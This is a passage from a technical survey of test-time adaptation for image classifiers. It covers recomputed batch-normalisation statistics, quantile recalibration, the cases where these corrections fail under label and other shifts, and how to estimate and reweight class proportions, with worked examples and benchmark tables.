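With $N=1$, a single image counts as much as the source statistics, and adapting to one image raised the error far above that of the source-only model. With $N=16$, adapting to one image reduced the error below that model's. Without blending ($N=0$), it took about eight images to beat the source-only model, and most of the gain came within the first 32. When Schneider and colleagues used all 50,000 images with the same corruption and no blending, the mCE was 62.2%, and accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. They recommend $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images, and suggest trying $N=0$ first if 100 or more are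 available.

Noise in the mean explains only part of this table. According to the formula above, the best $N$ doesn't depend on $n$, but in the experiments it rose from 16 with a single image to 64 with 32 images. Some weight on the source statistics helped slightly even with 512 images, when there is little noise left to reduce.

Recomputing the statistics lowered mCE for all 25 standard image networks that Schneider and colleagues tested, typically by about 10 points. It also helped networks trained specifically to resist corruption. The mCE of one ResNet-50 trained with two kinds of heavy data augmentation fell from 53.6% to 45.4%.

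Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28% with their own ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with small images in ten classes, increasing the batch size beyond about 100 examples brought only marginal improvements. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also found a significant improvement from the same technique. These tests are favourable because every image in a batch usually has the same artificial corruption. Nado and colleagues report weaker results on more natural shifts.

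Matching means and variances doesn't make the feature distributions equal. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation leaves the correlations between channels unchanged. Nado and colleagues found that prediction-time statistics brought the covariance matrix of the last layer's features closer to its source value, but not equal to it. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris (2025) overlook this in *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement*, where they argue that batch normalisation removes correlations. Their derivation works only if the channels are already uncorrelated. Their method uses target statistics while training a network on the labelled source data, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's features on images from both domains. They report better robustness to corruption than earlier methods, and the error in the derivation doesn't contradict that result.

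### Changing the features to fit the stored statistics

AdaBN changes the statistics to fit the target features. One can also keep the source statistics and train the feature extractor until the target features fit them. Ishii and Sugiyama (2021), in *Source-free Domain Adaptation via Distributional Alignment by Matching Batch Normalization Statistics*, use this for cases where the source data are no longer available, for example for privacy reasons. They split a trained network just before one of its batch-normalisation layers and freeze everything from that layer onwards. The layer's stored means $\hat\mu_c$ and variances $\hat\sigma_c^2$ then stand in for the missing source features. If a batch of target features has means $\mu_c$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$ in the $C$ channels, the matching loss is

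$$\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(r_c^2+d_c^2-1-\ln r_c^2\big).$$

Here $r_c=\hat\sigma_c/\sigma_c$ is the ratio of the stored standard deviation to the batch's, and $d_c=(\hat\mu_c-\mu_c)/\sigma_c$ is the gap between the means in batch standard deviations. For each channel, the Kullback-Leibler divergence compares a normal distribution with the stored statistics to one with the batch statistics, and the loss averages this divergence over channels. The divergence is zero when the statistics match and about 5.3 for the channel above, which has a stored mean of 10 and standard deviation of 2, but a mean of 7 and standard deviation of 1 on the target data. A second loss is lower when predictions are confident for each image but varied across the batch.

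Ishii and Sugiyama compared their method with SHOT, an earlier source-free method that combines the second loss with training on the network's own predicted labels. On Office-31, their method did better when adapting from digital camera images to Amazon images (78.5% against 74.7%) and worse in the other direction (89.0% against 94.0%).

This method matches features using only the stored means and variances, so it can also swap classes. The second loss doesn't prevent a swap, because swapped predictions can be just as confident and varied as correct ones. Starting from the source-trained extractor may make a swap less likely.

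### Networks without batch normalisation

Most transformers, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, use layer normalisation. Like batch normalisation, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes both across the channels of a single example (in a vision transformer, separately for each patch). It does this the same way during training and use, so the network has no stored source statistics to replace. Group normalisation works similarly, but divides the channels of each image into groups and computes the statistics separately for each group.

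These layers already remove some shifts. If a scanner turns $x$ into $0.5x+2$ in every channel, layer normalisation gives the same output as before. But it can't correct a shift in one channel alone. Suppose three channels have the values 8, 10 and 12, which layer normalisation turns into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the scanner adds 4 to the first channel, the values become 12, 10 and 12, and all three outputs change, to 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Recomputed batch-normalisation statistics would have removed the added 4, because batch normalisation uses a separate mean for each channel.

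Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and measured an mCE of 72.4% on ImageNet-C. The network with batch normalisation had a higher error before adaptation (76.7%) but a lower one after it (62.2%). They suggest that activations shift similarly in networks without batch normalisation, but that the shift is harder to correct because no separate set of statistics captures it.

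Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, add such statistics after training. They pass 10,000 source images through the finished network and store the percentiles of each channel's values just after every normalisation layer, whatever its type. During use, they compute the same percentiles on each target batch and replace every value with the source value at the same percentile. Between the $j$-th and the next target percentile, the replacement follows a straight line:

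$$x\;\mapsto\;p_j^S+\frac{x-p_j^T}{p_{j+1}^T-p_j^T}\,\big(p_{j+1}^S-p_j^S\big).$$

Here $p_j^S$ and $p_j^T$ are the $j$-th percentiles of the source and the target batch. Matching percentiles can undo nonlinear shifts. Suppose a channel takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often and the shift squares them, giving 1, 4 and 9. The standardised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before the shift and, with recomputed statistics, −1.11, −0.20 and 1.31 after it, so the correction is only approximate. Matching percentiles recovers 1, 2 and 3 exactly. Mehrbod and colleagues prove exact recovery for a network with one hidden layer, provided that the percentiles are known exactly and the shift preserves the order of the values in each channel. If a shift reversed the order, matching percentiles would still align the distributions but would assign the values to the wrong images.

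The lowest and highest values in a batch are especially noisy, so Mehrbod and colleagues estimate the source extremes by averaging the minimum and maximum over 1,000 samples of 100 values each. With batches of 128 images, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 30.8% to 33.7%. The next table gives their average accuracy at the highest severity with the same batch size.

| Network | Normalisation | Unadapted | Recomputed statistics | Quantile recalibration |
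|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 19.4 | 32.5 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Group | 32.6 | not applicable | 36.2 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on a larger dataset | Layer | 40.6 | not applicable | 45.6 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | Layer | 24.6 | not applicable | 29.0 |

For the network with batch normalisation, recomputing the statistics accounts for most of the gain, and quantile recalibration adds about one point. Tent, which also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ on the target, reached 32.6%, but Mehrbod and colleagues reset it after every batch, so it could not carry over what it learned from one batch to the next. The two vision transformers gained four to five points. In these, they recalibrated only the upper half of the network because that worked better. They think this is because part of the signal in a transformer bypasses the normalisation layers, so recalibration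 does not adapt it.

Quantile recalibration is also sensitive to batch size, because it estimates 101 percentiles per channel from each batch instead of a mean and a variance. At the mildest severity, recalibrating with batches of 128 lowered the group-normalised network's accuracy from 70.6% to 69.0%. With batches of 512, accuracy was 70.8%.

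## Which shifts the recomputed statistics correct and which they make worse

Most of the gains in the previous section were on artificially corrupted images. Burns and Steinhardt, in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, tested AdaBN on other kinds of shift and found that it helped a great deal on some and lowered accuracy on others. They attribute the difference to an unstated assumption behind the method. As the previous section showed, recomputing the statistics exactly undoes a shift from $x$ to $ax+b$ in a channel if the scale $a$ and offset $b$ are the same for all target images and, in a convolutional layer, at every position in the feature map.

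The channel in the earlier example has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and it turns an input of 12 into an output of 2. If half the target images come from the old scanner and half from a new one that adds 4 to every activation, the mean over all target images is 12 and the standard deviation is 2.83. For the new scanner, recomputing the statistics changes the output from 5 to 2.6, which is close to the correct value of 2. For the old scanner, it changes the output from 2, which was already correct, to 0.5. A larger batch doesn't help, because 12 and 2.83 are the true mean and standard deviation of the mixture. Separate statistics for each scanner would solve the problem, if it is known which scanner took each image.

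*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports a similar effect on ImageNet-C with Tent, which also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$. When the target data mixed 15 kinds of corruption, larger batches generally raised accuracy, but accuracy stayed below the average achieved by adapting to each corruption separately.

The scale also has to be positive. If a shift inverts the contrast, so that $x$ becomes $20-x$, the channel's mean and standard deviation remain 10 and 2. Recomputing them therefore changes nothing, and the tissue that used to give an output of 2 now gives −1.

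Real shifts rarely fit the formula exactly. Burns and Steinhardt therefore add an error of at most $r$ to each value. If this error averages zero and is uncorrelated with $x$, and if $\delta=r/(a\sigma)$ is below 1, the restored value differs from the original by at most

$$2|x-\mu|\,\delta+\frac{r}{a}(1+2\delta),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the source mean and standard deviation. For the scanner that turns $x$ into $0.5x+2$, an error of up to 0.1 puts the restored value within 0.64 of the original 12. If the scanner instead shrank the activations to a tenth of their size, the same error would allow a difference of 4, or two standard deviations. Rescaling a faint signal to its normal size enlarges the error along with it.

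### Results on eight sets of images

Burns and Steinhardt used a ResNet-50 for the ImageNet datasets and a smaller network for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They computed the statistics from all the unlabelled target images, separately for each corruption and severity. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Stylized ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs with their texture and style altered in many different ways. For the last column, they computed the statistics from target images randomly cropped and flipped as in training, but the network classified the unaltered images. The figures are accuracies in percent.

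| Target images | Source-only | Recomputed | Recomputed with training augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (no shift) | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet (no shift) | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet (no shift) | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

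Without augmentation, recomputing the batch statistics raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points on the three corrupted datasets. It lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2 and on all three datasets without a shift.

### Why changes of texture and style fit the assumption

A convolutional filter responds strongly wherever an image contains a certain local pattern. If that pattern becomes more common in every image, the filter's average response rises. Burns and Steinhardt give the example of images that all become greener. If green was evidence of a frog in the source data, a slightly green target image is no longer much evidence of one, but a very green image still is. Subtracting the new mean makes this adjustment. Rescaling the variance corrects for weaker responses, such as when blur softens every edge and moves an edge filter's output closer to zero. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation returns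 the output to the range that the next layer received in training.

They also connect AdaBN to style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. Earlier research had shown that matching two images' batch-normalisation statistics is enough to transfer style. AdaBN does something similar for two whole datasets, giving the target's features the style of the source. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris express the same view in terms of the feature map, saying that its means and variances hold texture and appearance while the arrangement of its activations holds shape. One scale and one offset per channel can't move an activation from one position to another, so recomputing the statistics can't correct a change in arrangement.

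On this account, AdaBN should help most when local patterns change and least when objects, poses or scenes change. The results on ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 fit this prediction. Schneider and colleagues' tests also support it, since they found little benefit on ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong) and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings).

The results on Stylized ImageNet are weaker support. Burns and Steinhardt stress that adaptation raised accuracy by 43% relative to the source-only model, but that is a gain of 3.1 percentage points, and the adapted network still misclassified nine images in ten. If style were all that mattered, adaptation should have worked very well on this dataset. The gain was probably small because the images differ in style from one another, so no single scale and offset fits them all.

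Part of the account rests on a claim by Geirhos and colleagues that ImageNet-trained networks rely mostly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy a network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape (the contours of an object's parts). Newer training methods raised the figure for shuffled images to 62%.

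If these results are right, Burns and Steinhardt can't base their argument that AdaBN mainly repairs texture on the claim that networks mainly detect texture. But the results don't undermine the argument about scales and offsets, because the contours of small parts are local patterns too, and blur can weaken a filter's response to them just as it weakens its response to texture. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images rely more on colour and those trained on satellite images more on texture, so results on ImageNet may not apply to either.

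*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence. It compares the last-layer features of clean CIFAR-10 images with those of images containing Gaussian noise, class by class. The cosine similarity between the clean and noisy class means (1 if they point in the same direction), averaged over several network architectures, was 0.69 with source statistics and 0.99 with recomputed statistics. For the covariance matrices, the similarity rose from 0.75 to 0.97.

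The shift that remains after recomputing is therefore close to a change of scale in these features, but it can still lower accuracy. Suppose two classes have normally distributed features with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and the shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma_0^2$. A linear classifier that is right with probability $\Phi(q)$ on the source, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, is right with probability $\Phi(q\,\alpha/\gamma_0)$ on the target. Kim and colleagues measured $\alpha/\gamma_0$ at about 0.76, which would reduce an accuracy of 95% to 89% in this two-class model. The noise reduces the distance between the classes relative to their spread, and recomputing the statistics doesn't restore it.

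### Changed class proportions

Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on −2 for healthy patients and on 2 for ill ones. The classifier labels a patient ill if the feature is positive. Half the source patients are ill, and the error is 2.3%. In the target, seven eighths of patients are healthy and nothing else has changed, so the source-only model's error is still 2.3%.

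But the mean of the feature has fallen from 0 to −1.5, so recomputing it adds 1.5 to every value. The healthy patients are now centred on −0.5, and the classifier labels 31% of them ill, which makes the total error 27%. Matching the variance as well makes no difference, because it stretches the values around zero, where the classifier's boundary lies.

Burns and Steinhardt tested this on images by keeping only some of the ten CIFAR-10-C classes in the target, while the network could still predict any of the ten. Accuracy with recomputed statistics fell as they kept fewer classes, and was below 50% with a single class.

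Accuracy stayed high even with a single class when the last 16 of the network's 37 batch-normalisation layers kept their source statistics. Keeping source statistics in the first layers instead did not help. Later layers are more specialised, so their averages depend more on which classes are present. The pattern was similar but weaker on TinyImageNet-C. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes a later method, TTN, that sets how strongly to update each layer according to the estimated severity of the shift there.

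### A changed region of the image

Batch normalisation pools all positions in a feature map, so a change in one region affects how the network processes the rest. For example, suppose a map has only two positions. Activations at the first are centred on 2 for healthy patients and 6 for ill ones, with variance 1 in each group and equal numbers of patients in both. The classifier's boundary is at 4. The second position shows background, with activations centred on 4 and variance 1. The mean over both positions is 4, and the classifier's error is 2.3%.

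Now suppose the target images have a black background, which makes the second activation 0. The first activation is unchanged, so the source-only model still has an error of 2.3%. But the mean over both positions is now 2, so after recomputing, an activation of 2 becomes 4. This puts half the healthy patients above the boundary and raises the total error to 25%.

Burns and Steinhardt reach the same conclusion with incorrect variances. They give 1 before the change and ½ after it, which leaves out the distance between the classes and between the two positions. The correct variances are 3 and 6.5, so recomputing the statistics shrinks the activations by a factor of 0.68, whereas their figures would stretch them by a factor of 1.41. The classification error is the same with either pair of variances, because the mean alone determines which value lands on the boundary.

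They replaced the edges of each image with black, leaving only the central quarter of its area. This reduced the source-only model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 65.0%, and recomputing the statistics reduced it further, to 52.5%. On TinyImageNet, recomputing lowered accuracy from 22.6% to 11.8%. As in the example, plots of individual channels showed that the border changed the mean and the correction then distorted the activations in the centre.

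A border can leave both the class proportions and $p(y|x)$ unchanged, so covariate shift without label shift does not guarantee that AdaBN is safe.

### A changed mix within a class

The third failure can also occur with fixed class proportions. Suppose healthy patients come in two kinds, with a feature centred on −9 or on −1, each with variance 1. The classifier again labels a patient ill if the feature is positive. For simplicity, suppose everyone is healthy in both domains. Half of the source patients are of each kind, and the error is 7.9%. In the target, three quarters are of the kind centred on −9, which is easier to classify, so the source-only error falls to 4.0%.

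The recomputed statistics reflect only a fall in the mean from −5 to −7 and in the variance from 17 to 13. Reversing both changes moves the centre of the second kind from −1 to about 1.9, and the classifier now labels 95% of these patients ill. The total error is 24%.

Burns and Steinhardt found a similar change of mix in their baseline. Image networks usually train on randomly cropped images, and for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, cropping adds black padding at the edges. One filter in the first layers responded to this padding with a separate peak of activations. Test images have no padding, so the peak disappears and the channel's mean falls. AdaBN then raises all the other activations to compensate. This appears to be why recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy on unshifted images.

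Applying the training augmentation while computing the statistics keeps the padding in both domains. This removed the loss on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and added about three points on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNetV2, it turned a loss of 2.3 points into a gain of 0.6. Most of the harm on ImageNetV2 therefore came from the missing augmentation, and AdaBN has little effect on this shift once the augmentation is applied.

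The remedy lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%, still above the source-only model's 38.1%. Accuracy may have dropped because the usual ImageNet augmentation enlarges random crops, which also changes the scale of noise and blur, so the statistics no longer match the images the network has to classify.

*Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) weighs bias, variance and skewness to decide how much to trust a test batch over the training statistics. Better estimates of the target statistics would not prevent the failures in the three examples above, because the target means and variances there are already exact and the errors come from correcting a harmless difference.

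Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the assumption fails. If it holds exactly, subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same distribution of activations in source and target. The first example fails this check because its two peaks have equal weight in the source but a ratio of seven to one in the target. A black border also fails it, because the border adds a spike at one value. Passing the check does not prove the assumption, since inverted contrast leaves a symmetric distribution unchanged. Burns and Steinhardt warn that the assumption may be hard to assess in practice.

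### Confidence

Burns and Steinhardt found that recomputing the statistics sharply reduced expected calibration error on corrupted and stylised images. This error is the average gap between a network's accuracy and its confidence, measured over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Confidence is the probability the network gives to its predicted class.

| Target images | Source-only | Recomputed | Recomputed with training augmentation |
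|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 21.5 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 25.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 30.9 | 12.9 | 14.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.9 |

A network can be better calibrated and still make poor predictions. On Stylized ImageNet, accuracy was only 10%, and the adapted network is wrong almost as often as before. Its average confidence fell from about 38% to 23%, assuming the calibration gap is all overconfidence.

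### Measurement shift

In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2022) describe the favourable cases by what causes the shift. They assume that the measuring system turns an underlying scene into pixels, so a new scanner, stain or camera changes the pixels but not the scene. They call a shift a *measurement shift* if restoring the features each scene had before the shift is enough to recover accuracy.

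Many standard benchmarks contain other kinds of shift. In Office-31, the desk chairs in one domain look different from those in another, so a network may need new features to recognise them. This would help explain why AdaBN gained only 1.2 points on Office-31.

Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, contains measurement shift. A network that detected tumours with 99.3% accuracy at the source hospital averaged 55.8% at four others, where guessing would give about 50%. Recomputing the statistics raised the average to 84.0%, or to 82.6% when only ten target images (five of each class) were used.

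Measurement shift can involve more than a change of scale and offset in each channel, as Eastwood and colleagues show with altered images of 47 handwritten characters. They compared AdaBN with their own method, BUFR. BUFR stores a histogram of each source feature and retrains the feature extractor on the target data until the target histograms match, starting with the first layers and gradually including later ones.

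| Accuracy (%) | Mildest shift | Average over shifts | Most severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 78.5 | 29.5 | 3.8 |
| Recomputed statistics | 84.9 | 46.2 | 3.7 |
| Histogram matching, all layers at once | 86.4 | 74.4 | 15.3 |
| BUFR | 87.0 | 86.1 | 84.6 |

One shift turns a white character on black into a pink one on green. A first-layer filter that detected horizontal edges now responds to other patterns, and rescaling its output can't turn it back into an edge detector. BUFR instead changes the filter itself. On the most severe shift, most of BUFR's advantage comes from its training order, which protects the later layers while the early ones adapt. For many of the shifts, retraining only the first two blocks of layers was enough.

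The comparison disadvantages AdaBN because Eastwood and colleagues define the most severe shift as the one on which AdaBN does worst, and they chose the settings of the trained methods using labelled target data. AdaBN's calibration error also rose on that shift, from 42.6 to 52.4, so the improvement that Burns and Steinhardt found does not hold for every shift.

Recomputing the statistics can work very well when the measuring conditions change but the class proportions don't. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, using RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of human cells. The task is to identify which of more than 1,100 genetic treatments the cells received. Temperature, reagents and handling differ slightly between experiments, which changes the images, but the treatments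 are equally common in each experiment. AdaBN raised accuracy on new experiments from 70.3% to 86.0%, and from 28.7% to 40.4% on a version with fewer colour channels and different training data.

On that second version, AdaBN also raised accuracy from 34.1% to 42.5% on held-out images from the same experiments as the training data. The source statistics average over 33 experiments and may fit none of them well, so recomputing them for each experiment can help even on experiments seen in training.

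One can apply the same correction to a network's output without changing its batch-normalisation layers. Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026), in *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, did this with UNI and Virchow2, two large pre-trained networks for tissue images. The task was to grade how strongly a stain shows a protein, on a three-grade scale. They gave each source feature the target's mean and standard deviation, then trained a linear classifier on the result. They scored the classifier by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each grade, then averages across grades.

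| Average macro-F1 over six transfers | UNI | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.566 | 0.530 |
| Means matched | 0.677 | 0.665 |
| Means and standard deviations matched | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| Full covariance matched (CORAL) | 0.605 | 0.637 |

Matching the means accounts for most of the gain. Matching the full covariance did worse, probably because the target sets were too small to reliably estimate the covariances among 1,024 or more features.

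Matching means and standard deviations improved the score in nine of the twelve combinations of network and transfer and lowered it in three. Two of those three were on the transfer for the protein TROP2, where the score fell from 0.817 to 0.792 with UNI and from 0.893 to 0.819 with Virchow2. For both networks, this transfer had the highest score before correction. When the original features already work well, there is little room for improvement, and matching can still do harm if the means differ because the mix of patients is different.

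## Correcting for class proportions that differ in the target

Feature matching and recomputed statistics can both do harm when class proportions differ between source and target. Under label shift, one can correct for the change by estimating the new proportions from unlabelled target data and then adjusting the classifier to them.

### Estimating the proportions from a confusion matrix

Counting a classifier's predictions usually gives the wrong proportions, because the classifier makes mistakes. In the marker example from the first section, a classifier that predicts "ill" whenever the marker is present would call 68% of the target patients ill, although under label shift 80% of them are. Lipton and colleagues use labelled source data to estimate how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, and use those rates to correct the count.

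The correction solves $Cw=\mu$, the equation that IWDAN (the class-weighted version of DANN) also uses. $C$ is the classifier's confusion matrix on the source, $\mu$ holds the share of target examples predicted to be in each class, and $w$ holds the class weights. In the marker example the equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{ill}}\\w_{\text{healthy}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.68\\0.32\end{pmatrix},$$

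which gives weights of 1.6 and 0.4. Half the source patients are ill, so the target share is $1.6\times0.5=80\%$.

The classifier can be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, as long as $C$ is invertible, but a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 target patients, the estimated share of ill patients has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, ignoring any uncertainty in $C$. If the marker were present in 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the standard error would be about 16 points. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the smallest singular value of $C$, which is 0.3 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. They suggest choosing between classifiers using this value, which requires only source labels.

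If the classifier never predicts some rare class, $C$ is not invertible. Lipton and colleagues recommend replacing the predicted classes with predicted probabilities, or merging the class with another. Sampling error can also make a weight negative, and they set such weights to zero. They also suggest first testing whether the distribution of predictions has changed, since correcting for a shift that hasn't happened only adds noise.

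The main alternative, maximum likelihood, starts from the source proportions, adjusts every predicted probability to the current estimate of the proportions, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats. In the marker example, the estimate goes from 61% to 68% to 72% and eventually reaches 80%. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, report that maximum likelihood does better in practice than the confusion-matrix method, but their proof that it converges to the true proportions requires calibrated probabilities. They attribute the confusion-matrix method's larger errors to lost information. For example, when that method uses hard predictions, it treats a patient with a 51% chance of illness the same as one with a 99% chance.

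Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a newer estimator that counts the classes among the most confident predictions, then adds the remaining examples one at a time, adjusting each prediction to the running count. They report better estimates than maximum likelihood on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The method needs an accurate classifier that is confident about most examples. In the marker example, every prediction has the same 80% confidence, so the method would just count the predicted classes and return 68%.

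### Reweighting the predictions

Once the weights are known, one can adjust a source-trained classifier without retraining it. If it gives class $j$ the probability $f_j(x)$, the adjusted probability is

$$f'_j(x)=\frac{w_j\,f_j(x)}{\sum_k w_k\,f_k(x)}.$$

For a patient with the marker, the source probabilities of illness and health, 80% and 20%, become $0.8\times1.6=1.28$ and $0.2\times0.4=0.08$. Dividing 1.28 by their sum gives an adjusted chance of illness of 94%. Without the marker it is 50%. These are the label-shift figures from the first section.

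Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier with importance weighting, but this may do little for large neural networks. Garg and colleagues cite research in which importance weighting had almost no effect, after many epochs of training, on networks with more parameters than they needed to fit the data.

### When the classes look different in the target

Suppose 90% of the target's ill patients have the marker instead of 80%, while the rate among the healthy is still 20%. If 68% of all target patients have it, then $0.9\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.68$, and the true share of ill patients is about 69%, but the estimator still returns 80%.

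| | Share ill | Chance of illness with marker | Chance of illness without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unadjusted | 50% (assumed) | 80% | 20% |
| Source model, reweighted | 80% (estimated) | 94% | 50% |
| Truth | 69% | 91% | 21% |

Reweighting makes the prediction more accurate for patients with the marker but much less accurate for those without it. The clinic in the first section, which uses a 30% threshold, would now treat patients whose actual chance of illness is 21%.

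Lipton and colleagues propose checking the label shift assumption by applying the estimated weights to the source examples and measuring their distance from the target, for example with MMD. If the assumption holds, the distance should be no larger than sampling error. The check can't detect a violation in the marker example, because the weights always reproduce the 68% exactly. It is more informative when the inputs or features can take many values.

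González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, compared six ways of estimating class proportions in two-class problems under several kinds of simulated shift. Many methods that were robust to label shift were not robust to other kinds, and none was robust to all of them. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) develops estimators that tolerate contaminated data and outliers, but this tolerance may not help when a new scanner changes every image.

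### A benchmark in which both things change

RLSbench tests adaptation methods under relaxed label shift. It uses 14 datasets (11 image, 2 tabular and 1 text), which yield 56 source-target pairs. In some pairs, the target is held-out source data, so label shift holds exactly.

Garg and colleagues varied the class proportions by resampling the labelled target data to match proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions. Its parameters were $\alpha\,p_{t,0}(y)$, where $p_{t,0}$ is the original target distribution. They used $\alpha=10$, 3, 1 and 0.5, as well as the original proportions. Smaller values of $\alpha$ give larger shifts. By this formula, with two equally common classes and $\alpha=0.5$, one class makes up more than 95% of the target in about half of all draws. With $\alpha=10$, the share of each class has a standard deviation of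 15 percentage points around a mean of 50%. Two draws at each of the five levels give 560 pairs.

They trained more than 30,000 models on these with 13 adaptation methods. Some methods, such as DANN and CDAN, match features, and others, such as recomputed statistics and Tent, adapt a network that is already trained. A third group uses *self-training*, in which a network labels the target data and then trains on those labels. FixMatch, for example, predicts a label from a slightly altered copy of an image and, if the prediction is confident enough, trains on a heavily altered copy with that label. Noisy Student labels all the target data, trains a new network from scratch on the labeled data, and repeats. Every method used the same network and data augmentation on a given dataset, and was tested on target examples not used in training.

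The changed proportions also worsened the results of methods other than domain-adversarial training. Most methods beat the source-only model with the original proportions or small shifts, but at $\alpha=0.5$, every method on images except Noisy Student did worse than that model.

### Resampling, then reweighting

Garg and colleagues combine two known corrections into a procedure that works with almost any adaptation method.

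1. Resample the labelled source data so that every class is equally common.
2. Label the target training data with the current network.
3. Resample the target data so that every *predicted* class is equally common.
4. Train for one epoch on the two resampled sets with the chosen adaptation method, then return to step 2.
5. When training ends, estimate the target's class proportions from the network's predictions on held-out source and target data.
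6. Multiply the predicted probability of each class by its estimated proportion, and rescale so that they add up to 1.

For step 5 they mainly use a variant of the confusion-matrix method that minimises $\|Cw-\mu\|_2+\lambda\|w-1\|_2$. The second term keeps the weights close to 1 when the data give little evidence of a change. Step 6 doesn't need to divide by the source proportions because the classes were equally common in the network's training data.

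The resampling is meant to let the adaptation method deal only with changes in how the classes look, and the reweighting then restores the true proportions. But step 3 depends on the predicted labels. Suppose 90% of target patients are ill and the network is right for 80% of patients in each class. It predicts "ill" for 74% of patients, of whom 97% are ill, and "healthy" for 26%, of whom 69% are ill. Taking equal numbers from both groups gives a sample in which 83% of patients are ill, only slightly closer to 50% than the original 90%. If the network were right for 95% of each class, 66% of the sample would be ill.

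The procedure can also get stuck in the same way as IWDAN. If perfectly matched features make the network predict "ill" for half the target patients, resampling changes nothing, and step 5 estimates that 50% are ill.

Resampling can make recomputed statistics work much better. In the last section's example, where seven eighths of the patients were healthy, recomputing the mean raised the error to 27%. Balancing the target sample first, using the source-only model's predictions, gives a mean of −0.12 instead of −1.5 and an error of 2.8%.

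Reweighting needs care when batch statistics are recomputed on the target, because the proof behind the confusion-matrix method requires the same fixed classifier in both domains. Without resampling, the adapted network in that example predicts "ill" for 39% of target patients, although only 12.5% are ill. Correcting this with a confusion matrix measured under the *source* statistics still gives about 39%. Measuring the matrix by running held-out source data through the adapted network, with its target statistics frozen, gives the correct 12.5%. With a new scanner, however, the target statistics wouldn't suit the source images, and this matrix would be wrong too.

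### How much the correction helps

Garg and colleagues report that the full procedure often raises accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions change a lot, and changes it by less than half a point when they don't. Under small shifts, reweighting slightly lowered the accuracy of recomputed statistics, Tent and Noisy Student. The next table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the eleven image datasets and all five levels of shift, so the gains are much smaller than under severe shifts alone.

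| Method | Uncorrected | Resampled | Reweighted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9 | not tested | 69.0 | not tested |
| Recomputed statistics | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Tent | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| CDAN | 71.4 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

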